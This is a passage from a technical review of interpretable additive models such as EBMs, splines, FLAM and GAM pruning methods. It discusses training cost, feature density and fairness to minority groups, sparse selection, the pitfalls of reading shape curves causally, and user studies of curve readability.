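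The EBM's position depends partly on how it was run. Billa and colleagues limited it to 100 to 200 rounds, compared with the package's default limit of 50,000, and probably to no more than two pairs. In the four-case example from the section on boosting, 200 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 would leave 13% of the effect unlearned. With default settings, the EBM could have taken much longer to train. On the other hand, each job had a single processor core, so the EBM could not train its bags in parallel as it normally would.

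The name is also a little misleading, because sparsity alone does not make training slow. Lasso regression, which sets many of its weights to exactly zero, trained quickly. Training is slow when a method searches a huge number of possible structures or fits flexible curves. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other. The TabArena figures suggest that the tax is much smaller when the EBM is compared with black boxes, at least with default settings.

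### Ways to cut the cost

Binning already removes most of the computation needed to find a cut, but it makes the cut less precise. With 100,000 cases and 1,024 bins, each bin holds about 98 cases, and a threshold that falls inside a bin is moved to one of its borders. Using fewer bins saves little more computation, because the software still has to read every case. With 10,000 cases, going from 1,024 bins to 256 reduces the computation per step by only 7%.

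Training the outer bags in parallel doesn't change the result, but the number of bags limits the speedup. According to a comment in AutoGluon's code, EBMs currently run in parallel only across outer bags, so a model with one bag uses one core. On a machine with eight cores, 14 bags take two rounds of training and 8 bags take one. According to InterpretML, 8 bags are reasonable on many datasets. Using fewer bags mainly makes the error bars less reliable, because they come from the spread across bags. If the bags' heights are roughly normally distributed, the estimate of that spread is uncertain by about 20% with 14 bags and 27% with 8.

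Running the steps within a bag in parallel is harder, because each tree depends on the residuals from the previous tree. Lou and colleagues report that a version of backfitting that updates all the curves at once is easier to run in parallel but can reach much worse solutions. The boosting method with built-in confidence intervals can fit all its features at once only if they overlap very little in what they explain.

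Users can also stop training early. A June 2025 release listed on Ecosyste.ms lets a program interrupt the fitting, and AutoGluon uses this feature to enforce a time limit. A model stopped this way may have curves that are too flat, because boosting builds them up from zero. Other changes that month could add time. Earlier in June, the developers had raised the limit on rounds to 50,000 and increased the default number of pairs. The release that added the interruption also caused long delays on some datasets until a fix came out six days later.

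Better code has also sped up training. InterpretML's *Releases* estimates that version 0.4.3, from August 2023, trained about 2.75 times as fast on yes-or-no outcomes and 1.3 times as fast on numerical ones. That version used Intel processor instructions that handle several numbers at once, and switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, which are less precise. A copy of the changelog published by Safety, a software-security service, warns that the calculation fails if the outcomes add up to more than 3.4 × 10³⁸, a limit few users will reach.

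For splines, mgcv has a separate function, bam, for large datasets. It processes the rows in blocks and adds each block's contribution to XᵀX, so it never holds all of X in memory. For the example with 1,471 columns and 100,000 rows, X would take up 1.2 GB and XᵀX only 17 MB. An optional setting also rounds the feature values to a limited number of levels, much as binning does for trees, which loses some detail. With yes-or-no outcomes, bam saves time by updating λ in every round of P-IRLS, but this makes it less certain to converge.

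GAMformer, a model from 2024, is a neural network trained in advance. It takes a new dataset as input and estimates all the shape functions in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network, so it needs no further training, boosting passes or search for λ. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes it as the first foundation model for GAMs.

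Most of the computation then happens in the advance training, which someone has to do only once, but users lose control over how the curves are made. They can read the finished graphs as they would for any GAM, but they can't raise a roughness penalty or change the number of rounds if a curve looks wrong. The shapes also depend on the data used in that training, so the network may reproduce an unusual pattern less faithfully than a model fitted directly to the new dataset would.

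## Feature density: how widely the model spreads its predictions

Two additive models can predict equally well even if one gets nearly all of its accuracy from three curves and the other needs thirty. Chang and colleagues use the term feature density for how widely a model spreads its predictions across features. They argue that low density is risky because a model that relies on a few strong features can hide the effect of race or ignore a feature that matters only to a small group of people. Other researchers worry more about models with hundreds of curves, which nobody will read, and have developed ways to remove most of the curves.

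### How to compute density

The calculation starts from a finished model and never refits it:

1. Remove all the curves, so that only the intercept is left, and measure the error on the test data.
2. Restore whichever curve reduces the error on the validation data most, and measure the test error again.
3. Repeat step 2 until all the curves are back.
4. Plot the test error against the number of curves, on a scale where the intercept alone has an error of 100 and the full model has an error of 0. The density is the area under this line, as a percentage of the whole plot.

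Suppose a model has three features and its errors are 100, 40, 10 and 0. Straight lines between the points give three trapezoids, each a third of the plot wide, with average heights of 70, 25 and 5. The density is (70 + 25 + 5)/3 = 33.3. If the errors are 100, 5, 0 and 0, the average heights are 52.5, 2.5 and 0, and the density is 18.3.

If every feature reduced the error by the same amount, the line would run straight from 100 to 0 and the density would be 50. The minimum density is 50/D, where D is the number of features. It occurs when one feature provides the whole reduction, which makes the area a single triangle. With three features the minimum is 16.7, so a model with a density of 18.3 is nearly as sparse as possible. With the 57 features of the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-III, the minimum is 0.9.

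This makes densities hard to compare across datasets. A conversion helps: density/100 × D + 0.5 is the average position, in the order of restoration, of the features that reduce the error. In the first example, 60% of the reduction comes from the first feature, 30% from the second and 10% from the third. The average position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and the formula gives the same number. The greedy EBM has a density of 17.0 on COMPAS, a six-feature dataset on reoffending, and 14.8 on MIMIC-III, so it looks denser on COMPAS. The average positions are 1.5 and 8.9. (These figures assume that Chang and colleagues also joined the points with straight lines.)

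Density also doesn't measure how many curves a model has. A model can have 300, none of them flat, and still have a density close to zero if its predictions depend mostly on the first few.

### Density on ten datasets

The table gives the average densities on the ten datasets of the 2021 study, along with five of the individual results.

| Model | Average | Adult | Breast cancer | COMPAS | Credit card fraud | Heart disease |
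|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, one random feature per tree | 21.7 | 33.9 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 26.9 | 28.7 |
| EBM | 20.4 | 27.1 | 8.6 | 18.3 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Logistic regression | 19.4 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 32.6 |
| Splines | 19.3 | 20.5 | 23.4 | 17.3 | 19.1 | 15.4 |
| XGBoost, one split per tree | 18.8 | 29.0 | 7.0 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 25.0 |
| Lasso | 17.9 | 21.3 | 6.6 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 30.8 |
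| FLAM | 17.2 | 21.1 | 7.7 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Greedy EBM | 16.2 | 22.6 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 21.8 |

The metric mostly behaves as expected. The EBM is denser than its greedy version on all ten datasets, and drawing a random feature for each tree makes XGBoost denser on nine. The lasso, which sets many weights to zero, is never denser than ordinary logistic regression. But the differences between fitting methods can be small, as on COMPAS, where the average position is 1.6 for the EBM and 1.5 for the greedy version.

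Splines show no clear pattern in feature density. They are the densest of the eight models on four datasets and the sparsest on three, so their middling average is a poor guide to their density on new data. A smoothness penalty does not favour using either few features or many.

Chang and colleagues write in their conclusion that XGBoost and the EBM are both denser than splines. The averages contradict this for ordinary XGBoost, which has a density of 18.8 against 19.3 for splines. XGBoost is denser on six of the ten datasets, but splines have the higher average because their density on the breast cancer data is more than three times XGBoost's. Since the published densities have no error bars, a gap of half a point is too small to settle the order.

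### What a sparse model can hide

COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Adult contains data from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In both datasets, race and sex are weaker predictors than several other features. The greedy EBM's graphs show little or no effect of either, while the ordinary EBM's show much larger effects. Yet on COMPAS the two models rank defendants about equally well, with AUCs of 74.5 for the greedy version and 74.3 for the ordinary one.

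A flat curve for race in the greedy model's graphs shows only that the model doesn't use race directly. Correlated features, such as postal code, could carry the same effect, and readers would be unlikely to look for it in those features' graphs. Someone who saw only the greedy model's graphs might therefore wrongly conclude that the data contain no racial bias, so Chang and colleagues recommend dense models for finding bias.

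They also concede there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth. A dense model can err in the other direction. In the earlier example of two features that agree in 95% of cases, cyclic boosting gave part of the effect to a feature that had none. It could do the same with race if race correlates with, say, the number of previous arrests. A visible effect in a dense model is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the data are biased.

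A model's overall density is also a poor guide to what any one graph will show. On COMPAS, FLAM is nearly as sparse as the greedy EBM, but FLAM's graph for race does show an effect, as does the spline's.

### Losses for small groups

Density might also affect how well a model predicts for minorities. If a feature matters only to a rare group, a greedy algorithm can neglect it with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Chang and colleagues tested this with the cross-entropy loss, which averages −log(p) over all cases, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table shows the effect of removing race from the ordinary EBM.

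| Group | People | EBM | Greedy EBM | Change, greedy | Change, EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COMPAS, all* | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
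| *Adult, all* | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.4% | +1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | +5.6% | +0.7% |
| Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unfair to minorities. The COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this. There are only 31 Asian defendants, and a single one could account for almost the whole difference, if the probability that the model gave to that person's actual outcome fell from 0.5 to 0.2. There are only 11 Native American defendants, and the greedy model predicted better for them. (The racial groups in the published table also add up to only 5,663 people, so it leaves out 509 defendants.)

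The groups in Adult are larger, and loss rose by 19% for the 271 people in "Other". But the greedy EBM did worse for everyone in this dataset, including the white majority, so the comparison mixes the effect of sparsity with that of a poorer overall fit. Too little use of race is also unlikely to be the main cause, because removing race from the ordinary EBM raised this group's loss by only 1%. The greedy model may have made too little use of some other feature that matters for this group, but the study does not identify one.

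Percentages also exaggerate differences for groups whose loss is already low. For women in Adult, the greedy EBM's loss was 7.4% higher than the ordinary EBM's, compared with 4.8% higher for men. But the absolute increase was smaller for women (0.011) than for men (0.015), because the ordinary EBM's loss was 0.152 for women and 0.321 for men.

Removing sex from the ordinary EBM gave the most convincing result. On Adult, this raised the loss by 5.8% for the 10,771 women and 1.5% for the 21,790 men, and the increase for women was also larger in absolute terms. With groups this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Losing one feature can therefore hurt one group much more than another, though this result doesn't show how often a greedy algorithm drops such a feature by itself.

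### The current EBM is greedier

The EBM in this study was purely cyclic, while current versions are mostly greedy. When the maintainer discussed greedy boosting on GitHub, the default was still 1.5 greedy steps per sweep step, not 10. The maintainer likens boosting that discards sweeps and uses a low ratio to XGBoost, which suggests a current EBM may be sparser than the 2021 one.

InterpretML's overview page still calls the EBM a "cyclic gradient boosting" model, so users may not realise this. Anyone who fits an EBM to look for hidden bias should fit a second one with greedy_ratio set to 0 and compare the graphs for the sensitive features.

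### Too many graphs to read

The argument for sparsity is that people can only make sense of a limited number of features. Yang and colleagues say that a GAM that uses every feature of a high-dimensional dataset can be as hard to interpret as a deep decision tree, whereas a small tree that uses a few features is easy to follow. An EBM always has at least one term per feature, so with 300 features it has at least 300 graphs.

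The US Census Bureau wanted to predict which areas would have low response rates, because each percentage point of extra response saves about $85 million in follow-up visits. *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates With Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions* (Ibrahim, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best model in a public competition used nearly 340 features. The Bureau did not adopt it. The winning models were black boxes, and some of their features were not publicly available or gave officials nothing to act on.

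The Bureau instead used a linear regression with 25 features, which was less accurate but more useful. Three neighbourhoods in Washington, DC, had similar predicted response rates for different reasons. One had a large Hispanic population and could benefit from forms in Spanish. Another had a stable population that community partnerships could reach, and the third had many young people who moved often and might respond to web advertising. Officials could see these differences because there were few enough characteristics to compare across the areas.

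Dropping features often reduces overall accuracy only slightly. For numerical outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no significant difference between the lasso and ordinary linear regression, although the lasso used fewer features. The EBM's scores tended to be lower on datasets with more features, while linear models did relatively well. But these results are averages over all cases, so they can hide the kind of harm to small groups that concerns Chang and colleagues.

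### Pruning a fitted EBM

Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, keep the usual fitting method and remove terms afterwards. Their procedure treats each curve or heat map as a new feature whose value is the term's contribution to the prediction:

1. Fit an EBM in the usual way.
2. Make a table of contributions, with a row for each case and a column for each term.
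3. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the outcome from this table, with no negative weights.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty on separate data.
5. Multiply each term by its weight and delete the terms whose weight is zero.

For a numerical outcome and n cases, step 3 minimizes

(1/2n) Σ (yi − β0 − Σ βj·fj(xij))² + λ Σ βj

over the weights βj ≥ 0. Each curve keeps its shape, and the weight only makes it taller or flatter. A negative weight would turn a graph upside down, which is why the procedure rules it out.

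If the terms are uncorrelated and the EBM has estimated their curves correctly, the best weight for a term under the penalty is 1 − λ/vj, or zero if this is negative, where vj is the average of the term's squared contributions. With λ = 0.02, a strong term with a standard deviation of 0.5 has vj = 0.25 and gets a weight of 0.92. A weak term with a standard deviation of 0.1 has vj = 0.01, so its weight is zero and it drops out of the model.

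Greenwell and colleagues tried this on data from 1,822 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The task was to predict how fast a patient's condition would decline. The original EBM had 369 curves and 10 heat maps, and its mean squared error was 0.265. Pruning reduced the 379 terms to 19 with little change in the error.

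The 19 remaining graphs are harder to read than you would expect from their number. They include all ten heat maps but only nine of the curves, and every heat map involves the same feature, Onset.Delta. Its own curve was deleted, so a reader has to combine ten heat maps to see how it affects the prediction. A heredity rule would prevent this by allowing a pair of features only if one or both also have their own curves. GAMI-Net, the neural-network model of Yang and colleagues, has such a rule, and Greenwell and colleagues suggest adding one to their method.

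In the other example, which predicts who will buy caravan insurance, pruning worsened the predictions more. It cut the number of terms from 95 to 12 and lowered the AUC from about 0.755 to 0.728. The deviance was 0.459 with the intercept alone, 0.420 for the pruned model and 0.414 for the full one, so the pruned model kept 86% of the full model's improvement. The 800 customers with the highest predictions included 134 buyers under the pruned model and 131 under the full one.

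Both results make the pruned models look slightly better than they are, because Greenwell and colleagues chose the penalty using the same test data they used to report the errors. They admit this for the insurance example and recommend a final check on fresh data. They also report only overall scores. A curve for race with a modest effect is the kind of term the lasso deletes, so pruning could bring back the problem dense models are supposed to avoid.

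But pruning has an advantage over fitting a sparse model from the start, because it begins with the full set of graphs. A user can look at the curves for sensitive features before deleting anything, then compare each group's losses before and after pruning. InterpretML provides the functions scale, which multiplies a term by its weight, and sweep, which deletes terms that no longer contribute.

### Models that are sparse from the start

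FLAM can drop whole features during fitting because it penalizes the size of each curve. The Sparse Additive Model (SAM) works similarly. *The Partial Response Network* (2019) describes SAM as computationally efficient, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that the available software ran into numerical problems with thousands of cases and hundreds of features.

Penalties of this kind also shrink the terms they keep. In the pruning example, the strong curve lost 8% of its height so that the weak one could be removed. An alternative is the L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each term kept, whatever its size. Removing an uncorrelated term adds vj/2 to the error in the formula above, which is 0.125 for the strong term and 0.005 for the weak one. With a penalty of 0.01 per term, the strong term therefore stays at full height and the weak one is removed.

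With a fixed penalty per term, the software has to search through combinations of terms, and an exact search can take days. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster search that does not guarantee the best answer. The method turns each numerical feature into many yes-or-no features, one for each possible threshold, so each selected threshold adds a step to the feature's curve. The algorithm removes one step at a time and looks for a better replacement. To save time, it calculates a lower limit on each candidate's loss and skips the candidate if that limit is above the best loss so far.

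On a dataset of about 10,000 loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO, the method selected 19 steps from 1,917 candidates in under five seconds. Its AUC was close to the best an earlier study had reported for black-box models, which was about 0.8. These 19 steps are much easier to understand than the 19 terms of the pruned ALS model, because each step is just one threshold and one number. On COMPAS and a Dutch dataset about reoffending, models with a fixed penalty per step were also more accurate than lasso models.

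Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to whole curves and heat maps, with a separate penalty for smoothness. On the census data, their models used about half as many features as an EBM and predicted about as well as boosted trees and neural networks. Allowing pairs also reduced the number of features by about 30% compared with sparse additive models limited to single-feature curves. Readers of the smaller model have fewer features to understand but must also interpret heat maps.

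In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) choose the terms before fitting the final model. They train an ordinary neural network, measure how strongly it combines different sets of features, and keep the sets above a threshold. To limit the search, they consider a larger set only if enough of its smaller subsets have passed. They then train a small network for each selected set and add the outputs.

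On MIMIC-III, their model had an AUC of 0.848 with single features only and 0.855 with pairs. An EBM with pairs had 0.840 and an unrestricted neural network 0.844, so careful selection did at least as well as using all the features. However, one of the lasso's scores looks wrong. Its AUC was only 0.568, yet its area under the precision-recall curve was higher than the EBM's (0.396 versus 0.375). With at least one baseline in doubt, a lead of one or two hundredths over the EBM is not strong evidence that sparse selection predicts better.

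## What the graphs can and cannot be trusted to show

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to use on patients, because a less accurate system with readable rules had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing.

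The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on such a model might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate. According to Caruana and colleagues, the project's researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they had no good way to find out which other patients the networks put at risk.

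### The pneumonia graphs of 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pairwise interactions to data on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died. The asthma graph clearly showed the old pattern, with a contribution below zero for patients with asthma. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they want further investigation before anyone changes those graphs.

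For asthma, "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" proposes either deleting the graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. On 4,352 test patients, the GAM with pairwise interactions had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. With about 470 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a sampling error of roughly 0.01, so the exact order is uncertain.

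Those scores describe the models before any repair, and a repair could well lower them. Suppose that 11% of patients without asthma die, and that 20% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 6%. The data contain only the 6%, so the model learns that asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.66. For deciding whom to admit, the right figure is the effect under ordinary care, where asthma raises them by 0.70. But the learned figure predicts better on test data from the same hospitals, so an accuracy score cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires someone who knows about asthma to look at the graph.

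### Why a curve is not a causal effect

A curve shows how the prediction changes with one feature while the other features in the model stay fixed. Changing that feature in real life can have a quite different effect, because of treatment or for other reasons.

A feature's graph may show only part of its effect, because the rest can appear in the graphs of other features. Old age adds far more to the log-odds in the pneumonia model than in the hospital readmission model, where it adds only about 0.03. One of several reasons Caruana and colleagues give is that the readmission data have nearly 4,000 features, many of which describe a patient's illness more specifically than age does. If age makes people ill and the illness brings them back to hospital, much of age's effect appears in the graphs for the illnesses.

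A curve can also include the effect of an unrecorded variable. The risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at age 67, where the error bars are fairly narrow. Many patients in the 1990s would have retired around 65, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed their activity, their insurance or their willingness to seek care early. If so, adding retirement status to the data and retraining the model would change the age curve.

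The graph jumps again at age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. That would help rule out chance, but a hidden cause would produce the same jump in every sample.

### Missing values that look like effects

Some details of a curve come from how people prepared the data. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to MIMIC-II, a dataset on 24,508 intensive-care patients. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. In the EBM and FLAM curves, the risk of death drops sharply at a ratio of 332, although one would expect it to fall steadily as the ratio rises, because low values mean poor lung function.

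Doctors often do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* gives the average as 323.6 and the share of missing values as 60%, so the two studies may have used slightly different versions of the data. Either way, most patients at that value were not tested because their lungs seemed healthy.

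The model predicts well for this large group, so its overall accuracy barely suffers. But it may endanger a patient whose measured ratio really is about 323, because it gives that patient the healthy group's low risk. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because the two groups share one point on the graph but need different risk scores. It is better to leave missing values unfilled, so that InterpretML can put them in their own bin.

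More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can do more harm, and the harm can be harder to notice. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* also tried random forests and nearest neighbours, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. The true values were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower ones. This mixed healthy patients with sick ones across the range from 0 to 800 and lowered the predicted risk of the sick ones. The graph had no single large drop to reveal the problem.

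Software can search for missing values that were filled in with a feature's average. The method in the same study computes the second difference at each bin, which is large where the curve spikes. It flags the most extreme 5% of bins and warns the user if one of them contains the feature's average. On MIMIC-II, it raised a warning for 4 of the 13 continuous features, including one whose spike was too small to notice by eye.

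The pneumonia data have a different gap. Heart rate is missing for 91% of patients, mostly because it was normal, and is coded as 0. No patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The EBM fills this range with a flat line at +0.22, while the contribution at 0 is −0.04. If a hospital began to enter normal heart rates, the model would raise its estimate of these patients' odds of death by about 30% for no medical reason. Editing works here because no patients lie in the gap. The researchers lowered the line to about the level of the patients coded as 0.

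### The blood-pressure dips

In the MIMIC-II data, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. XGBoost's curve is similar, but the spline and FLAM curves lack the dips. Chang and colleagues believe doctors use these values as treatment thresholds. Patients just above a threshold would then get more aggressive care and survive more often than patients just below it.

One of Chang and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on treatment thresholds as the explanation. They kept the patients' features but replaced the recorded deaths with outcomes generated by a spline model, which made the true curve for blood pressure smooth. The EBM and XGBoost still drew an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Treatment thresholds cannot explain these, because the smooth model generated every outcome. Chang and colleagues blame the models' built-in tendency to draw steps. The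 clustering of blood-pressure readings at certain values may also contribute.

Some of the original dips may still be real, but the trees' curves alone are weak evidence for them. The drop in the PF ratio is much better supported. The filled-in average explains exactly where it occurs, and FLAM found it too, even though FLAM penalizes jumps.

### Recovering known curves

The experiment was part of a larger test of data fidelity, meaning how closely a model's curves match the true patterns in the data. Nobody knows the true curves behind a real dataset, so Chang and colleagues created some:

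1. They took a real dataset and fitted an EBM, XGBoost, FLAM, splines and logistic regression to it.
2. They treated each fitted model as the truth and used it to generate new outcomes for the same cases. This gave five versions of the dataset.
3. They fitted eight methods to each version and measured the average distance between the learned curves and the true ones.
4. They scaled the results so that the closest method scored 100 and the furthest scored 0.
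5. They kept each method's lowest score across the five versions.

The last step is necessary because a method tends to do best on curves of its own kind. The table shows the lowest scores for five of the methods.

| Dataset | FLAM | XGBoost | EBM | Splines | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.9 | 30.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 42.5 |
| Telephone customers | 20.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
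| Heart disease | 86.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 52.4 |
| MIMIC-II | 62.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III | 65.2 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 27.0 |
| Pneumonia | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| *Average* | 53.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 20.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based models are the most trustworthy additive models, partly because of their fidelity. The table supports this for XGBoost but not for the EBM, which scored far below FLAM. The EBM scored slightly higher than splines on average but lower on four of the six datasets, including MIMIC-II.

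The scores are relative, so a 0 means only that a method was the furthest of the eight from the truth on one version of the data. The distance is an average over cases, so errors in parts of a curve with few cases have little effect on it.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the methods that predicted best had the most faithful curves. They ranked the methods on AUC and on fidelity, then counted how many places lower each method ranked on fidelity, with 0 if it ranked no lower. The average drop was 1.22 places for splines and 0.47 for the EBM. A good AUC is therefore weaker evidence of faithful curves for splines than for the other methods, especially if the true curves have jumps.

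### Equally accurate models with different curves

The steep spline curve and the flat FLAM curve for length of stay in the COMPAS data come from models with almost the same AUC, 74.3 and 74.2. We cannot tell from the AUC which curve is right, because few defendants had long stays. If 1% of them did, only about 2% of the pairs of defendants that the AUC compares would include one of them. Even if one model ranked all of those pairs correctly and the other ranked them all wrongly, their AUCs would differ by only 2 points. The actual AUCs varied by about 1.5 points between random splits of the data.

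In the region with little data, the curves mostly reflect the two methods' different penalties, since splines penalize bending and FLAM penalizes changes in height.

Correlated features allow disagreement even where data are plentiful. Suppose x1 and x2 both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome is x1 plus noise. A model that predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 is wrong about both curves. Its extra squared error is

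0.5² × 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.025

If the noise has a variance of 1, the RMSE rises from 1.000 to 1.012, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small test set. The graphs differ greatly, since one model has a flat curve for x2 and the other gives x2 half of the effect. The contrasting graphs for race from the greedy and ordinary EBMs are a real example.

Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss stays below a chosen limit. The loss includes penalties on the height of the curves and on their number of steps. In the example with x1 and x2, if we ignore the penalties and the limit allows 0.025 of extra error, we can move half of the effect from x1 to x2 and stay within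 the set, but we can raise both weights together by only 0.08. The data determine the combined effect of the two features much more precisely than they determine either curve.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether small details are real. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline model of pneumonia missed details in the age and temperature curves and was not much more accurate than logistic regression. They inferred that the extra detail in their own model was probably genuine. But when Chang and colleagues later compared splines and the EBM on the pneumonia data, without pairs, the splines had an AUC of 85.2 and the EBM 85.3, so the extra detail had hardly improved the predictions.

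Error bars from resampling do not include uncertainty about the choice of fitting method, because every resample is fitted with the same one. Fitting the data with a second method is a useful check. If splines and an EBM both show a bend, the bend probably doesn't come from either method's assumptions, though it may still come from a confounder or from filled-in missing values.

### Whether people read the curves correctly

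Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked doctors to judge statements about the risk curves of a GA²M. The doctors got 83% of 360 answers right, and their median rating of their own understanding was "Certain". Each statement had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. If the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer about two-thirds of the time. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can read such curves, but found that complex curves caused more trouble.

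To find out what makes a curve hard to read, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, collected ratings of 144 plots from 57 people. They had recruited 83 and excluded the 26 who made any mistake on a five-question test of reading line graphs. The plots came from three kinds of GAM fitted to 20 real datasets, without any information about what the features meant. Participants rated the mental effort for each plot from 1 to 9. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning places where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse:

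effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula gives a predicted effort of 3.9 for 4 kinks, 4.4 for 6 and 7.1 for 50. It explains 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, while an older measure based on trend reversals explains 85.7%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, removing half of a curve's 50 kinks would lower the predicted effort by less than one point. A staircase that only rises has no kinks, so the formula predicts that it is as easy to read as a straight line, however many steps it has.

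The formula describes how hard people felt the plots were to read. Kruschel and colleagues also report, from a preliminary analysis, that more participants misread values on the plots with high predicted effort. But some kinks are worth keeping. The drop in the PF ratio adds kinks to its curve, and smoothing out the drop would hide the best clue to a problem in the data.

Heat maps are probably harder to use than curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes an additive model called CALM, which replaces heat maps with several curves per feature. For bicycle rentals, it has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. In the study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction would change with the hour, using either these curves or a GA²M's curve and heat maps. They answered 54% correctly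 with CALM and 34% with the GA²M. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65% and 31%.

The gap is large, but the study did not balance the order of the two models or the datasets used with them, so practice or an easier dataset could explain part of it. CALM's developers also ran the study. Even with CALM, participants got nearly half of the questions wrong. CALM was less accurate than an EBM with pairs on eight of 14 numerical datasets and more accurate on one.

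If many models are equally accurate, each user could have the one that suits them best. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tried this with 108 people who had management experience and played the part of managers at a bicycle-rental company. The researchers trained 92 EBMs with similar accuracy (R² of at least 0.83) that differed in which features they left out, how many pairs and bins they had, and which curves had to keep rising or keep falling.

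All participants rated the helpfulness of several models. An algorithm then used the ratings to choose a final model for each of the 53 people in the treatment group, while the 55 in the control group got one at random. Everyone wrote five insights for managing the company, which the researchers scored from 0 to 6. The average score was 1.82 with a personalized model and 1.88 with a random one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ratings of usefulness, ease of use and mental effort did not differ significantly either.

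The algorithm chose 44 different models for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that users have distinct needs. But 53 random draws from the 92 models would give about 40 different ones on average. They also found that users rated particular settings consistently, but with only a few ratings per setting, their measure of consistency is above zero even for random ratings. The insights scored low and most only described the plots, so the task may have been too shallow to show whether a better-suited model helps.

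### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing a model's curves on screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, delete it, draw a straight line across it or force it to keep rising. To force a rise, the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins with more cases. The tool records every edit and can undo it.

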